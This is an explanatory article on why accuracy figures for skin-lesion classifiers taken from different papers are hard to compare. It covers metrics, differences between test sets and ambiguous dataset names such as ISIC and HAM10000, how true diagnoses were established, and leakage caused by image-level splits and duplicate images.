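# Comparing skin-lesion classifiers with published studies: why accuracies from different papers mislead, and how to compare fairly

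## What a published accuracy figure for a skin-lesion classifier reports

A skin-lesion classifier is a computer program that diagnoses a mole or other skin growth from a photograph. Some classifiers only distinguish benign growths from malignant ones. Others choose from a list of conditions that includes melanoma, one of the most lethal skin cancers, and the nevus (plural nevi), or ordinary mole.

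A skin-lesion classifier outputs numerical scores, which are then converted into a diagnosis. In 2016 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership that keeps a public archive of skin images, ran an open contest for these classifiers. *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (Gutman, Codella et al., 2016) describes the rules. Entrants had to give each image a score between 0.0 (benign) and 1.0 (malignant). A threshold, normally 0.5, then turns the score into a diagnosis. A classifier with seven possible diagnoses produces a score for each and chooses the diagnosis with the highest score.

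*Skin Cancer Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2018) reports that all 25 teams in that contest's classification task used convolutional neural networks. These networks learn from labelled examples which patterns of colour, edge and texture go with each label. Because labelled skin images are scarce, teams usually start with a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a very large collection of non-medical pictures, and then train it further on images of skin lesions.

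The photographs are either clinical, taken with an ordinary camera or phone, or dermoscopic, taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that removes the reflection from the skin's surface and so makes deeper layers visible. Gutman and colleagues put the accuracy of expert dermatologists at about 60% with the unaided eye and at 75–84% with a dermatoscope. The gain depends on training, though. In *Diagnostic accuracy of dermoscopy*, a 2002 meta-analysis, Kittler and colleagues found that inexperienced examiners did no better with the instrument than without it.

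Programs, too, seem to do better with dermoscopic images. *Accuracy of computer diagnosis of melanoma* (Rosado et al., 2003) pooled thirty studies and compared them by log odds ratio, which is higher when a test better separates diseased from healthy cases. Studies on dermoscopic images reached 4.2 and studies on clinical photographs 3.4. The difference could be due to chance (P = .08), but it is reason enough not to treat an accuracy on phone pictures and an accuracy on dermoscopic images as results on the same task.

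### Training, validation and test images

Before building a classifier, researchers divide their images into three groups. They fit the network to the training set, and they check its performance on the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They use the test set only after the model is finished, and the score on it is the one that should appear in the results table. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisers of ISIC's 2018 contest supplied 10,015 training images, 193 validation images and 1,512 test images, and withheld the correct answers for the last two groups.

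The third group exists because a network can fit its training images so closely that its score on them predicts little about its performance on new ones. Scores on validation images have a milder form of the same problem. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), the researchers used 2,003 validation images both to decide when to stop training and to score their classifiers. They warn that the resulting scores are optimistic, and they saved the official ISIC 2018 test set for the final benchmark.

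Some papers don't clearly separate validation accuracy from test accuracy. The 2026 paper *Improved CNN with BiLSTM model for early melanoma and skin lesion classification* uses HAM10000, a public collection identical to the 10,015 ISIC 2018 training images, split into 7,010 images for training, 1,502 for validation and 1,503 for testing. It reports a validation accuracy of 98.7% at the point where training stopped, and an accuracy of 98.7% in its main results table. A reader cannot tell whether the figure in the table was measured on the test images or repeats the validation score.

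When a collection is too small to spare a separate test set, researchers often use cross-validation. *Skin disease diagnosis using decision and feature level fusion of deep features* (2025) divided 200 images into five groups of forty, trained a model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served once as the test set. The published figure is the average of the five rounds, so it describes five slightly different models rather than any single one.

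### Reading the measures off one small table

Suppose a test set holds 40 melanomas and 160 nevi, and a classifier produces these answers:

| True diagnosis | Classifier answers "melanoma" | Classifier answers "nevus" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Nevus | 16 | 144 | 160 |

This is a confusion matrix, and all the common measures except AUC come straight from it.

- Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier got right: (30 + 144) / 200 = 87%.
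- Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that it called melanoma: 30 / 40 = 75%.
- Specificity is the share of nevi that it called nevi: 144 / 160 = 90%.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the shares for each class: (75% + 90%) / 2 = 82.5%.

Papers from computer science tend to call sensitivity "recall" and to report it with precision, the share of "melanoma" answers that are correct. Precision here is 30 / 46, or 65%. The F1-score, also common, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

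Accuracy counts the 10 missed melanomas and the 16 false alarms as the same kind of mistake, although they have different consequences for patients. The top result in the 2016 contest, on 379 test images, had an accuracy of 85.5% and a specificity of 94.1%, but its sensitivity was 50.7%, so it missed about half of the malignant lesions. Accuracy also gives the most weight to the most common diagnosis. A program that answered "nevus" every time would score 80% on the table above. Brinker and colleagues therefore call accuracy a reasonable measure only where the classes are of roughly equal size. Codella and colleagues ranked the 2018 entries by balanced accuracy because the share of each disease in a collected dataset, especially melanoma, may not match its share in real life. The winner scored 0.885 on balanced accuracy and 0.851 on plain accuracy, so balanced accuracy can be higher than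 plain accuracy as well as lower.

Every figure so far depends on the threshold. If a team lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, the classifier catches more melanomas and raises more false alarms, although the network has not changed. The AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma has a higher score than a randomly chosen nevus. The example set contains 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the melanoma scored higher in 5,760 of them. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A clinic still needs a threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee that the one chosen is sensible.

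### The table that compares papers

A paper that introduces a new classifier usually has a table comparing its accuracy with that of earlier published methods, with the new classifier in the last row and the highest number in bold. *Skin disease diagnosis using decision and feature level fusion of deep features* has a typical one for HAM10000. It lists twelve earlier papers with accuracies from 80.4% to 95.8%, followed by the new model with 96.1% in bold. Many of the cells for precision, recall and F1-score contain only dashes, probably because the team copied the figures from the earlier papers instead of rerunning the models.

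All the rows in that table use the same dataset, but they may not use the same test images. ISIC at first released HAM10000 for training only, without a labelled test set, so teams made their own, commonly by holding back 20% of the images. If two teams each pick 20% at random, on average only a fifth of one team's test images will also be in the other's.

Other comparison tables identify the images less precisely. The one in *Improved CNN with BiLSTM model for early melanoma and skin lesion classification* has columns for method, architecture, accuracy, melanoma recall and number of parameters, but none for the dataset. It lists the new model's 98.7% in bold under nine earlier results between 93.4% and 97.6%, and readers can't tell from the table which images were used for any of the nine. *Hybrid Vision Transformer–CNN Architecture with Optimized Feature Selection for Skin Cancer Classification*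 (2026) does have a dataset column, with five blocks of rows and the proposed model on top in each. One block is labeled "ISIC", the name of an archive that has supplied a different selection of images to each of several contests. The earlier results in that block range from 71% to almost 94%.

The habit is common in other medical imaging too. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed the classification and segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% of them put the best method's results in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the lead was statistically significant.

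HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) is a news report on a meta-analysis of 11 prospective studies, which examined more than 2,500 patients as they came in. Dermatologists reached a pooled sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2%, and the AI systems performed comparably. That is a good result for the AI systems, but it is far below 98.7% and the other figures in the high nineties.

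### How old the complaint is

Researchers have objected to comparing accuracies from different papers since at least 2008. In *Digital Image Analysis for Diagnosis of Skin Tumors*, Blum, Zalaudek and Argenziano (2008) listed the systems that different groups had built between 1987 and 2007. The studies ranged from 20 to 3,544 lesions. Melanomas made up 391 of 840 lesions (about 47%) in one 2004 study and 52 of 3,544 (about 1.5%) in the largest study, from 2007. Reported sensitivity ranged from 60.9% to 100%, and the two studies that reached 100% included 18 and 63 melanomas. Blum and colleagues concluded that the published results were difficult to compare, noted that different groups had rarely analysed the same set of images, and asked for an independent test set for every system.

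Mendonça, Ferreira and colleagues (2013) argued in *PH2: A dermoscopic image database for research and benchmarking* that nobody could compare the existing systems because each author had used different images. They published PH2, a collection of 200 dermoscopic images from one Portuguese hospital, so that everyone could test on the same ones. The ISIC contests, which began in 2016, had the same purpose and used many more images.

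The remedy worked in part. PH2 and the ISIC collections are now the usual test sets, but reviewers still make the same complaint. Brinker and colleagues reviewed 13 papers in 2018 and judged comparison "difficult and in many times impossible", mainly because many studies used private images for training or testing. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Risk Prioritization* (2021) acknowledges that its result on a private dataset is not directly comparable with nearly all other work, since the images, the list of diagnoses and perhaps the difficulty differed, but it still includes a table of other studies' results. In *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026), Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues reviewed 125 studies and declined to pool their figures, because values from different studies are not interchangeable.

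Testing on the same collection does not make two accuracies comparable, as PH2 shows. The 99.3% in *Skin disease diagnosis using decision and feature level fusion of deep features* comes from the five-way rotation described above, so each model was trained on 160 PH2 images and tested on the other 40. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports 95.5% with PH2 kept entirely out of development. The lower figure comes from a harder test, on pictures from a hospital new to the model, so it does not show that the second classifier is weaker. The same problem occurs elsewhere in medical imaging. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of children's chest X-rays, found that published figures on one dataset did not form a valid ranking because the split, measure and threshold differed from paper to paper.

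### What the difference between two papers is made of

Esteva and colleagues in 2017 and Haenssle and colleagues in 2018 both adapted Google's Inception v3 network to tell melanomas from benign nevi in dermoscopic images. The first group reported an AUC of 0.94 and the second 0.86. According to Brinker and colleagues, the first group tested only on lesions with a biopsy-proven diagnosis, while the second lacked biopsies for some of its images and did not give the exact number it had trained on. The gap of 0.08 may come from the training images, the test images or the way doctors had settled the true diagnoses, and the two AUCs alone are not enough to separate these causes.

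A little algebra makes the general problem plain. Write acc(A, X) for the accuracy of classifier A on a set of test images X. One paper publishes acc(A, X) and another publishes acc(B, Y). The difference between them splits into two parts:

acc(A, X) − acc(B, Y) = [acc(A, X) − acc(B, X)] + [acc(B, X) − acc(B, Y)]

The first bracket is A's lead over B on the same images, which is what a reader wants to know. The second is the change in B's accuracy from B's images to A's, which does not depend on how good A is. A comparison table gives only the sum of the two.

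In the HAM10000 table, the new model leads the best earlier one by 0.3 points, with an accuracy of 96.1% against 95.8%. These figures are equally consistent with the earlier model scoring 97% on the new paper's test images, which would make the new model 0.9 points worse, or 93%, which would make it 3.1 points better.

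## Find out which images each study was tested on

The size of the second bracket in that equation depends on how much the two papers' test images differ, so a comparison starts with finding out which test images each paper used. Comparison tables seldom include this information, so a reader usually has to look in each earlier paper's data section. Sometimes the number of test images appears only in a confusion matrix.

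Many rows use images from the same few public collections. Yu, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements and challenges of artificial intelligence in dermatology*, reviewed research on China and counted the public collections used in 144 studies: 58 used ISIC 2018, 57 used ISIC 2017, 35 used ISIC 2016 and 33 used PH2, with some using several. The table below describes these and a few others that recur. The image counts for the contests come from ISIC's list of collections, and the class counts for the 2016, 2017 and 2019 contests come from Yu and colleagues. The counts for HAM10000 come from Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*.

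| Collection | Images | Diagnoses and their shares | Image type | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 (2013) | 200 | Common nevus 40%, atypical nevus 40%, melanoma 20% | Dermoscopic | One hospital in Portugal |
| MED-NODE (2015) | 170 | Nevus 59%, melanoma 41% | Clinical | One hospital in Groningen, Netherlands |
| PAD-UFES-20 (2020) | 2,298 | Six diagnoses | Clinical, by smartphone | 1,373 patients in Brazil |
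| ISIC 2016 | 900 training, 379 test | Benign 81%, malignant 19% | Dermoscopic | ISIC archive |
| ISIC 2017 | 2,000 training, 150 validation, 600 test | Nevus 67%, melanoma 19%, seborrheic keratosis 14% | Dermoscopic | ISIC archive |
| HAM10000 (the training set of ISIC 2018 task 3) | 10,015 | Nevus 66.9%, melanoma 11.1%, benign keratosis 11.0%, basal cell carcinoma 5.1%, actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease 3.3%, vascular lesion 1.4%, dermatofibroma 1.1% | Dermoscopic | University clinic in Vienna, skin cancer practice in Queensland |
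| ISIC 2018 task 3, official test set | 1,512 | The same seven diagnoses | Dermoscopic | 1,196 from Vienna and Queensland, 316 from four other countries |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 training, 8,238 test | Training images: nevus 51%, melanoma 18%, basal cell carcinoma 13%, benign keratosis 10%, actinic keratosis 3%, squamous cell carcinoma 2%, vascular lesion 1%, dermatofibroma 1% | Dermoscopic | Barcelona, HAM10000 and an older collection called MSK |
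| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 training, 10,982 test | Melanoma or not | Dermoscopic | Barcelona, Vienna, New York, Sydney, Queensland; Athens in the test set |
| ISIC 2024 | 401,059 training | Skin cancer or not | Crops, 15 mm wide, from 3D photographs of the whole body | Patients who had total-body photography |
| MILK10k (2025) | 10,480, two for each of 5,240 lesions | Eleven diagnoses | One clinical and one dermoscopic image per lesion | Vienna, Ankara, Queensland, New York, Skopje |

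Basal cell carcinoma is a common cancer that rarely spreads to other organs but destroys tissue where it grows. Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease are early growths that can progress to squamous cell carcinoma. Sun damage causes them, though some cases of Bowen's disease come from a virus. Seborrheic keratosis, dermatofibroma and the vascular lesions in these sets are harmless.

The collections also differ in what they exclude. For HAM10000, Tschandl and colleagues removed out-of-focus pictures, growths under the nails and on mucous membranes, and all lesions without pigment. The Barcelona collection BCN20000, which went into ISIC 2019, includes lesions on nails and mucous membranes, weakly pigmented lesions, and lesions too large for the dermatoscope's field of view. ISIC 2019 can therefore include kinds of melanoma that HAM10000 excludes.

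Patients with dark skin are almost absent. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) covers 21 public collections with 106,950 images in all. Only 2,436 images came with a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very pale) to VI (very dark). Ten of those showed type V and one showed type VI. All the patients in PH2 had type II or III.

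MILK10k is the main ISIC release from the past two years. The accompanying *MILK10k Benchmark* has 479 further lesions whose diagnoses ISIC withholds, so that anyone can submit answers and get a score. ISIC's additions in 2026 are narrower, such as 3,008 dermoscopic images from a trial in which patients checked their own skin for melanoma. The dataset list for ISIC's 2026 workshop includes MILK10k and no newer contest (ISIC, 2026).

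### Names that stand for more than one set of images

"ISIC" alone does not identify a test set. According to *IMA++* (2025), the ISIC archive holds over 1.2 million images, of which more than 120,000 are public dermoscopic ones. In February 2018 it held 13,786. Tschandl and colleagues list those 13,786 images as "ISIC 2017" in their table of collections, although the 2017 contest had only 2,750. Researchers also make their own selections from the archive, such as ISIC-DICM-17K, which has 8,530 melanomas and 8,530 other lesions. A classifier "tested on ISIC" may therefore have been tested on a set that was half melanoma.

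The label "ISIC 2018" causes the most confusion, because that contest had separate tasks with separate images. Task 3 was to diagnose lesions, and its training set was HAM10000, so a paper that reports diagnostic results on both "HAM10000" and "ISIC 2018" may be using the same collection twice. The official test set for task 3 was a different set of 1,512 images. Codella and colleagues took 1,196 of them from the two institutions behind HAM10000 and 316 from institutions in Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, and most entries did worse on the 316. A comparison table can label two scores "ISIC 2018" even though one comes from the official test set and the other from part of HAM10000.

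ISIC now publishes the diagnoses for the 1,512 images, so any team can use them. The "HAM10000" collection in its archive holds 11,720 images, which are the 10,015 training, 193 validation and 1,512 test images of task 3 combined. A team that downloads this version and holds back a random 20% would train on most of the official test set.

Tasks 1 and 2 of the same contest used 2,594 training images and 1,000 test images. Task 1 was segmentation, or drawing the outline of the lesion. "Accuracy" there is the share of pixels that a program correctly assigns to the lesion or to the skin around it. If a lesion fills 20% of a picture, a program that marks no lesion scores 80%. Researchers therefore also report the intersection over union, which is the area inside both the program's outline and the expert's, divided by the area inside at least one of them. Yu and colleagues tabulated 17 segmentation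 studies on ISIC 2018. Pixel accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 97.9%, and intersection over union from 82.4% to 89.2%. If someone copied the 97.9% into a table of diagnostic accuracies, a program that only outlines lesions would rank near the top.

Even reviewers get confused by the dataset names. Yu and colleagues list ISIC 2018 and HAM10000 as two collections, the first with 10,003 images in eight classes and the second with 10,015 in seven. The counts show that they are the same images. In that list, ISIC 2018 has 130 actinic keratoses and 197 squamous cell carcinomas, which add up to 327, the size of HAM10000's single class for actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease.

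*SegMan-based dual-prior network* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026), a paper on outlining lesions, also reports results on ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2 as three datasets. Treating them as separate is more justified here, because the paper uses the ISIC 2018 segmentation set. But ISIC says that set's 1,000 test images also come from HAM10000, so ISIC 2018 and HAM10000 may still share images.

ISIC has not released the test diagnoses for ISIC 2019 and ISIC 2020. An accuracy on "ISIC 2019" therefore comes either from a submission to the contest's server or from the team's own split of the 25,331 training images. HAM10000 supplied 10,015 of those images, so about 40% of the test images in a random split come from HAM10000. Wen and colleagues counted 12,413 images in BCN20000 in 2021, but the collection of that name in the archive now has 18,946.

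### Different test images from one collection

Once the collection is clear, the next step is to find which of its images the team tested on. Alsaade, Aldhyani and Al-Adhaileh (2021), in *Developing a Recognition System for Diagnosing Melanoma Skin Lesions*, reported 97.50% on PH2 and 98.35% on ISIC 2018 and concluded that their method outperformed the state of the art. They used 120 of the 200 PH2 images, 40 from each class, so melanomas make up a third of their set instead of a fifth. For ISIC 2018, they used a selection from HAM10000 with 200 nevi, 200 melanomas, 200 benign keratoses, 100 vascular lesions, 100 dermatofibromas, 22 basal cell carcinomas and 22 actinic keratoses. These add up to 844, although the paper gives the total as 840. Nevi are 67% of HAM10000 but 24% of this selection. The team held back a fifth of each set for testing, which is 24 images from PH2 and 168 from HAM10000.

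There is a simple check on figures like these. An accuracy is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of test images. With 24 images, 23 correct answers make 95.83% and 24 make 100%, so a score of 97.50% is impossible. With 120 images, 117 correct answers make exactly 97.50%. The sensitivity of 98.30% and specificity of 96.72% in the same row fit 58 of 59 and 59 of 61, and 59 + 61 is again 120. The headline figure for PH2 therefore seems to cover all 120 images, including those on which the network had trained. The 98.35% does not fit any whole number out of 168 either. The paper also tested two convolutional networks, and the better one's results do fit the held-out images: 91.67% is 22 of 24, and 94.05% is 158 of 168. (The check does not work for an average over repeated runs, which can take values in between.)

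Alsaade and colleagues compared the accuracy of their method with four earlier results: 93.1% from 2,146 "ISIC" images, 85.5% from 1,300 "ISIC 2017" images, 91.2% from 2,000 "ISIC 2017" images, and 81% from 50 PH2 images. The 85.5% equals the best accuracy in the 2016 contest, which had 1,279 images in all, so "2017" may be a mistake for 2016. None of the four results is known to come from the same test set as the new method's.

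Few recent papers pick images by hand in this way, but their test sets still vary. The next table shows five test sets called HAM10000 or ISIC 2018.

| Study | Name in the paper | Test images | How the team chose them | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest of 2018, task 3 | ISIC 2018 | 1,512 | Official test set | Diagnosis |
| Alsaade and colleagues | ISIC 2018 | 168 | A fifth of 840 selected images | Diagnosis |
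| The 2026 CNN and BiLSTM paper from the previous section | HAM10000 | 1,503 | 15% of the collection | Diagnosis |
| Wang and colleagues | ISIC 2018 | 1,000 | Official test set of the segmentation task | Outline |
| Wang and colleagues | HAM10000 | 2,003 | A random fifth of the collection | Outline |

Studies that use PH2 also test on different sets of its images. Wang and colleagues tested on a random 40, Alsaade and colleagues on 24, and the 2025 fusion paper described earlier on all 200, using a different part in each of five rounds.

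### How many answers the classifier could choose from

The number of possible diagnoses affects how hard the task is. A program that picks each label with equal probability is right 50% of the time with two labels, 33% with three, 14% with seven, 12.5% with eight and 9% with eleven. These figures hold whatever the class balance. An accuracy of 85% on the eight classes of ISIC 2019 is therefore further above random guessing than 90% on melanoma versus nevus.

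The same images can be used for different tasks, and the choice of task affects accuracy. PH2 has three classes, but many teams merge common and atypical nevi and classify lesions only as melanoma or not. Suppose a classifier recognises all 40 melanomas, and its only errors are confusing the two types of nevus in 20 of the 200 images. Its accuracy is 90% with three classes and 100% with two.

HAM10000 has a similar ambiguity when a team reduces its seven classes to benign and malignant. Tschandl and colleagues note that some authors regard actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease as precursors of cancer rather than cancers. The dataset has 1,627 malignant images (16%) if a team counts these conditions as benign, and 1,954 (20%) if it counts them as malignant. Two teams can therefore both report "benign versus malignant on HAM10000" while labeling 327 images differently.

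Studies can also differ in how they turn a classifier's scores into diagnoses. In the MILK10k benchmark, a score of 0.5 or more for a diagnosis counts as positive, so a classifier can give one lesion several diagnoses or none. ISIC ranks the entries by their mean F1-score across the eleven classes, which is not comparable with accuracy.

### How doctors settled the true diagnosis

A classifier's accuracy measures how often it agrees with the diagnoses recorded for the test images. The most reliable way to diagnose a lesion is to cut it out and examine the tissue under a microscope. Doctors do this only when they suspect something, so most harmless moles (nevi) never get a tissue diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues report that in the PH2 dataset, the melanomas have tissue diagnoses but most of the nevi do not. They put the share of images with a tissue diagnosis at 20.5%, or 41 images. Since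 40 of those are melanomas, only one nevus can have a tissue diagnosis.

HAM10000 used four reference standards. Just over half of the images have a tissue diagnosis. Some benign keratoses on the face have one from confocal microscopy, which images living skin at nearly the resolution of single cells. For nevi under observation, the team accepted no change over three visits or 1.5 years as proof that they were benign. For the remaining typical benign lesions, two of the dermatologists on the team gave their opinions independently, and the image went in only if both gave the same clear diagnosis. The mix varies greatly between the parts of the collection:

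| Images | Number | Share with a tissue diagnosis | Melanomas | Nevi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 | 20.5% | 40 | 160 |
| ISIC archive, February 2018 | 13,786 | 26.3% | 1,019 | 11,861 |
| HAM10000, all | 10,015 | 53.3% | 1,113 | 6,705 |
| HAM10000, Queensland practice | 2,259 | 100% | 342 | 803 |
| HAM10000, Vienna, old photographic slides | 439 | 100% | 67 | 350 |
| HAM10000, Vienna, digital database from 2005 | 3,363 | 77.1% | 680 | 1,832 |
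| HAM10000, Vienna, mole-monitoring system | 3,954 | 1.2% | 24 | 3,720 |

More than half of the nevi in HAM10000 come from the mole-monitoring system, which supplied only 24 of the 1,113 melanomas. Testing only on lesions with a tissue diagnosis therefore changes the mix of images as well as improving the labels. It leaves about 5,340 images, of which at most 57% are nevi. A team that tests on these images and a team that tests on a random fifth of the collection could both list their test set as "HAM10000" in a table.

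Most images in public collections have no recorded tissue diagnosis. Wen and colleagues found tissue diagnoses recorded for 20.4% of all images and 68.8% of the malignant ones. The overall share rises to about 25% if we exclude 20,220 images from contest test sets with unreleased diagnoses. Five of the 21 collections had no description of how the diagnoses were made. Tissue diagnoses are much more common in MILK10k, where ISIC reports that doctors had biopsied or removed 95.7% of the lesions.

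Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, measured how much the reference standard can affect a classifier's results. They took 804 images, half melanomas and half nevi, all with a tissue diagnosis. Dermatologists at nine German university hospitals then judged the images, about 21 to each image, and their majority verdict became a second label. The team trained a convolutional network, ResNet50, once with each set of labels and scored each version against both sets. They tested on 384 of the images in four-way cross-validation and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

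| Labels in training | Scored against dermatologists' majority | Scored against tissue diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.03% | 64.24% |
| Tissue diagnosis | 64.53% | 73.80% |

The top row is the one that matters for comparing papers. Both cells use the same training labels and test images, but accuracy is almost 11 points lower when measured against tissue diagnoses instead of the dermatologists' majority verdict. The network had learned to diagnose as the dermatologists did, including their mistakes. Their majority verdict matched the tissue diagnosis for 250 of the 384 test images (65.1%), so a network that copied them perfectly would have scored 65.1% against tissue. This network scored within a point of that.

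The 11-point difference can't serve as a standard correction, because Hekler and colleagues tested only one type of network on a small set of images, as they acknowledge. They also point out that every lesion had been biopsied, which makes these cases harder than average. The dermatologists' majority vote was wrong on 277 of the 804 images, about a third. The expert-opinion labels in HAM10000 are probably much more accurate, since they cover only typical benign lesions on which two experts agreed, so the effect there is likely to be smaller. Still, the experiment shows that accuracies from two papers can differ by several points just because the papers used different reference standards.

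### What to write down for each study

Before comparing accuracies, it helps to fill in the same short form for every study. "Not stated" is a useful entry because it marks a possible difference between studies. If two studies differ in their task, their accuracies should not go in the same column. For example, one study may outline lesions while the other diagnoses them, or one may distinguish two diagnoses and the other seven. The sections that follow give checks for differences in the other entries. The right-hand column shows the form filled in for the PH2 result of Alsaade and colleagues.

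| Fact to write down | Example: 97.50% on PH2 |
|---|---|
| Task, and the list of possible answers | Diagnosis: common nevus, atypical nevus or melanoma |
| Collection, with year, contest task and number of images used | PH2, 120 of 200 images |
| Image type | Dermoscopic |
| Number of test images, and how the team chose them | 24, a fifth of the 120, but the accuracy only fits all 120 |
| Number of images with each diagnosis | 40 of each in the 120 |
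| Clinics behind the test images, and whether they also supplied training images | One Portuguese hospital, which supplied both |
| Patients' skin types | II and III only |
| Reference standard for each diagnosis | Tissue for melanomas, no tissue for nearly all nevi |
| Measure | Accuracy |
| Test sets behind the earlier figures in the comparison table | Four other sets, of 50 to 2,146 images |

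## Check that test images were kept out of training

The form at the end of the last section records which images a study tested on, but not whether the classifier was also trained on those images or near copies of them. Such overlap is a form of leakage, in which information about the test images reaches the model while the team is training or tuning it. Leakage is usually an accident, and a comparison table doesn't show which accuracies it has inflated.

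### How a random split leaks

HAM10000 has 10,015 images of 7,470 lesions. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2025) reports that 1,956 of the lesions have two to six photographs each, taken at different angles or magnifications. These lesions account for 4,501 images, or 45% of the collection.

Suppose a team holds back a random 20% of the images for testing. Standard software shuffles the image files without grouping them by lesion. If a lesion has two photographs and one lands in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other is in the training set. If a lesion has three photographs and one lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Overall, about 39% of the test images, or roughly 770 out of 2,003, have another photograph of the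 same lesion in the training set.

A network can classify those 770 images correctly without having learned much about skin cancer. Two photographs of one mole share an outline, a pigment pattern and a diagnosis, so a network that has memorized the training picture can repeat its label for the test picture. Memorization doesn't help with the new lesions seen in a clinic.

The remedy is to split by lesion, so that all photographs of a lesion stay in the same subset. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, checked an existing image-level split of HAM10000 and found 765 lesions with photographs in more than one subset. They rebuilt the split by lesion, and their small network reached 82.1% accuracy on 1,503 test images. The 2026 CNN and BiLSTM paper from the first section also lists 1,503 HAM10000 test images but reports 98.7%. The gap of almost 17 points doesn't measure the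 effect of leakage, because the networks differ and Truong and colleagues chose theirs partly for speed.

Measuring leakage requires training the same model on both kinds of split, and the clearest examples come from other fields. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), one model for leukemia images had an AUC of 0.920 with a random split and 0.880 when no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a larger effect in brain scans, where putting slices from the same person in both sets inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%. The effect is probably smaller for skin lesions, because photographs of one mole vary more than neighbouring brain slices, which are nearly identical, and over half of the images in HAM10000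 are the only image of their lesion.

### Image, lesion or patient

| The team splits by | Stays on one side | Can still be on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Each file | Other photographs of the same lesion |
| Lesion | All photographs of a lesion | The patient's other lesions |
| Patient | All photographs of a patient | Copies filed under another patient's number |

For some collections, splitting by lesion changes almost nothing. In *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022) counted 32,701 lesion numbers for the 33,126 training images of ISIC 2020, so nearly every image shows a different lesion. They report 2,056 patients in one place and 3,078 in another. By either count, the average patient supplied more than ten images, and a network could learn to recognise that patient's skin.

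It's not clear that separating patients, rather than only lesions, matters much in practice. *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2025) compared the two kinds of split on PAD-UFES-20, HAM10000 and HIBA, a collection from a hospital in Buenos Aires. On HIBA, balanced accuracy was 91.8% with patients kept apart and 91.2% ± 1.4% with only lesions kept apart. The differences on the other two collections were also within the normal variation between runs. This evidence comes from one model, which was not tested on ISIC 2020 in this comparison.

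Papers do not always label their splits accurately. *CAMEO* (2026) describes its split of HAM10000 as "patient-aware" but groups the images by lesion number. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) sensibly groups images by patient where the collection has patient numbers, and by lesion where it does not.

Lesion numbers can be wrong. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) reports 45 cases in PAD-UFES-20 of two patients sharing a lesion number, and identical photographs of one patient under two lesion numbers. In HAM10000, Abhishek and colleagues used software to rank pairs of images by similarity and inspected the 1,000 most similar pairs. They found 18 that showed one lesion under two numbers, which is too few to matter much.

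### Merging several ISIC years

Many teams combine the ISIC contest sets to get more training images. Cassidy and colleagues checked the 2016 to 2020 training sets for duplicate files and deleted 14,310 of 71,372 images.

| Training set | Images | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2016 | 900 | 826 | 74 |
| ISIC 2017 | 2,000 | 801 | 1,199 |
| ISIC 2018 (HAM10000) | 10,015 | 10,015 | 0 |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 | 2,235 | 23,096 |
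| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 | 433 | 32,693 |

The team worked through the years in order and deleted the older copy of each repeated image. The count for 2018 is zero because ISIC used the whole HAM10000 collection again in later releases, not because HAM10000 is full of repeats.

Some repeated images also appear in both training and test sets. The ISIC 2019 training set includes 2,074 files with "downsampled" in their names, which are smaller versions of older images. Cassidy and colleagues matched these names against the earlier contests and found 594 of the 600 test images from ISIC 2017. A classifier trained on all of ISIC 2019 has therefore been trained on copies of 99% of the official ISIC 2017 test images. A search for identical files would miss these copies because resizing changes the file.

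The same paper surveys 35 well-cited studies that used ISIC images. Only 5 mention removing duplicates, although some of the other 30 may have done so without reporting it. Thirteen of the 35 used a single collection, which lowers the risk of duplicates. For one of the others, a 2020 paper by Nahata and Singh, the survey lists 35,348 images from ISIC 2018 and 2019. The two training sets add up to 35,346, so the study seems to have counted every HAM10000 image twice. If a team randomly split such a set into 80% training and 20% test images, about 45% of the test images would have an exact copy in training.

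Removing these duplicates can still leave photographs of the same lesion in both the training and test sets. Cassidy and colleagues deliberately kept different photographs of the same lesion, and ISIC 2019 has many: 23,247 of its training images have a lesion number, but there are only 11,848 different numbers. A team that uses the cleaned list therefore still has to split the images by lesion.

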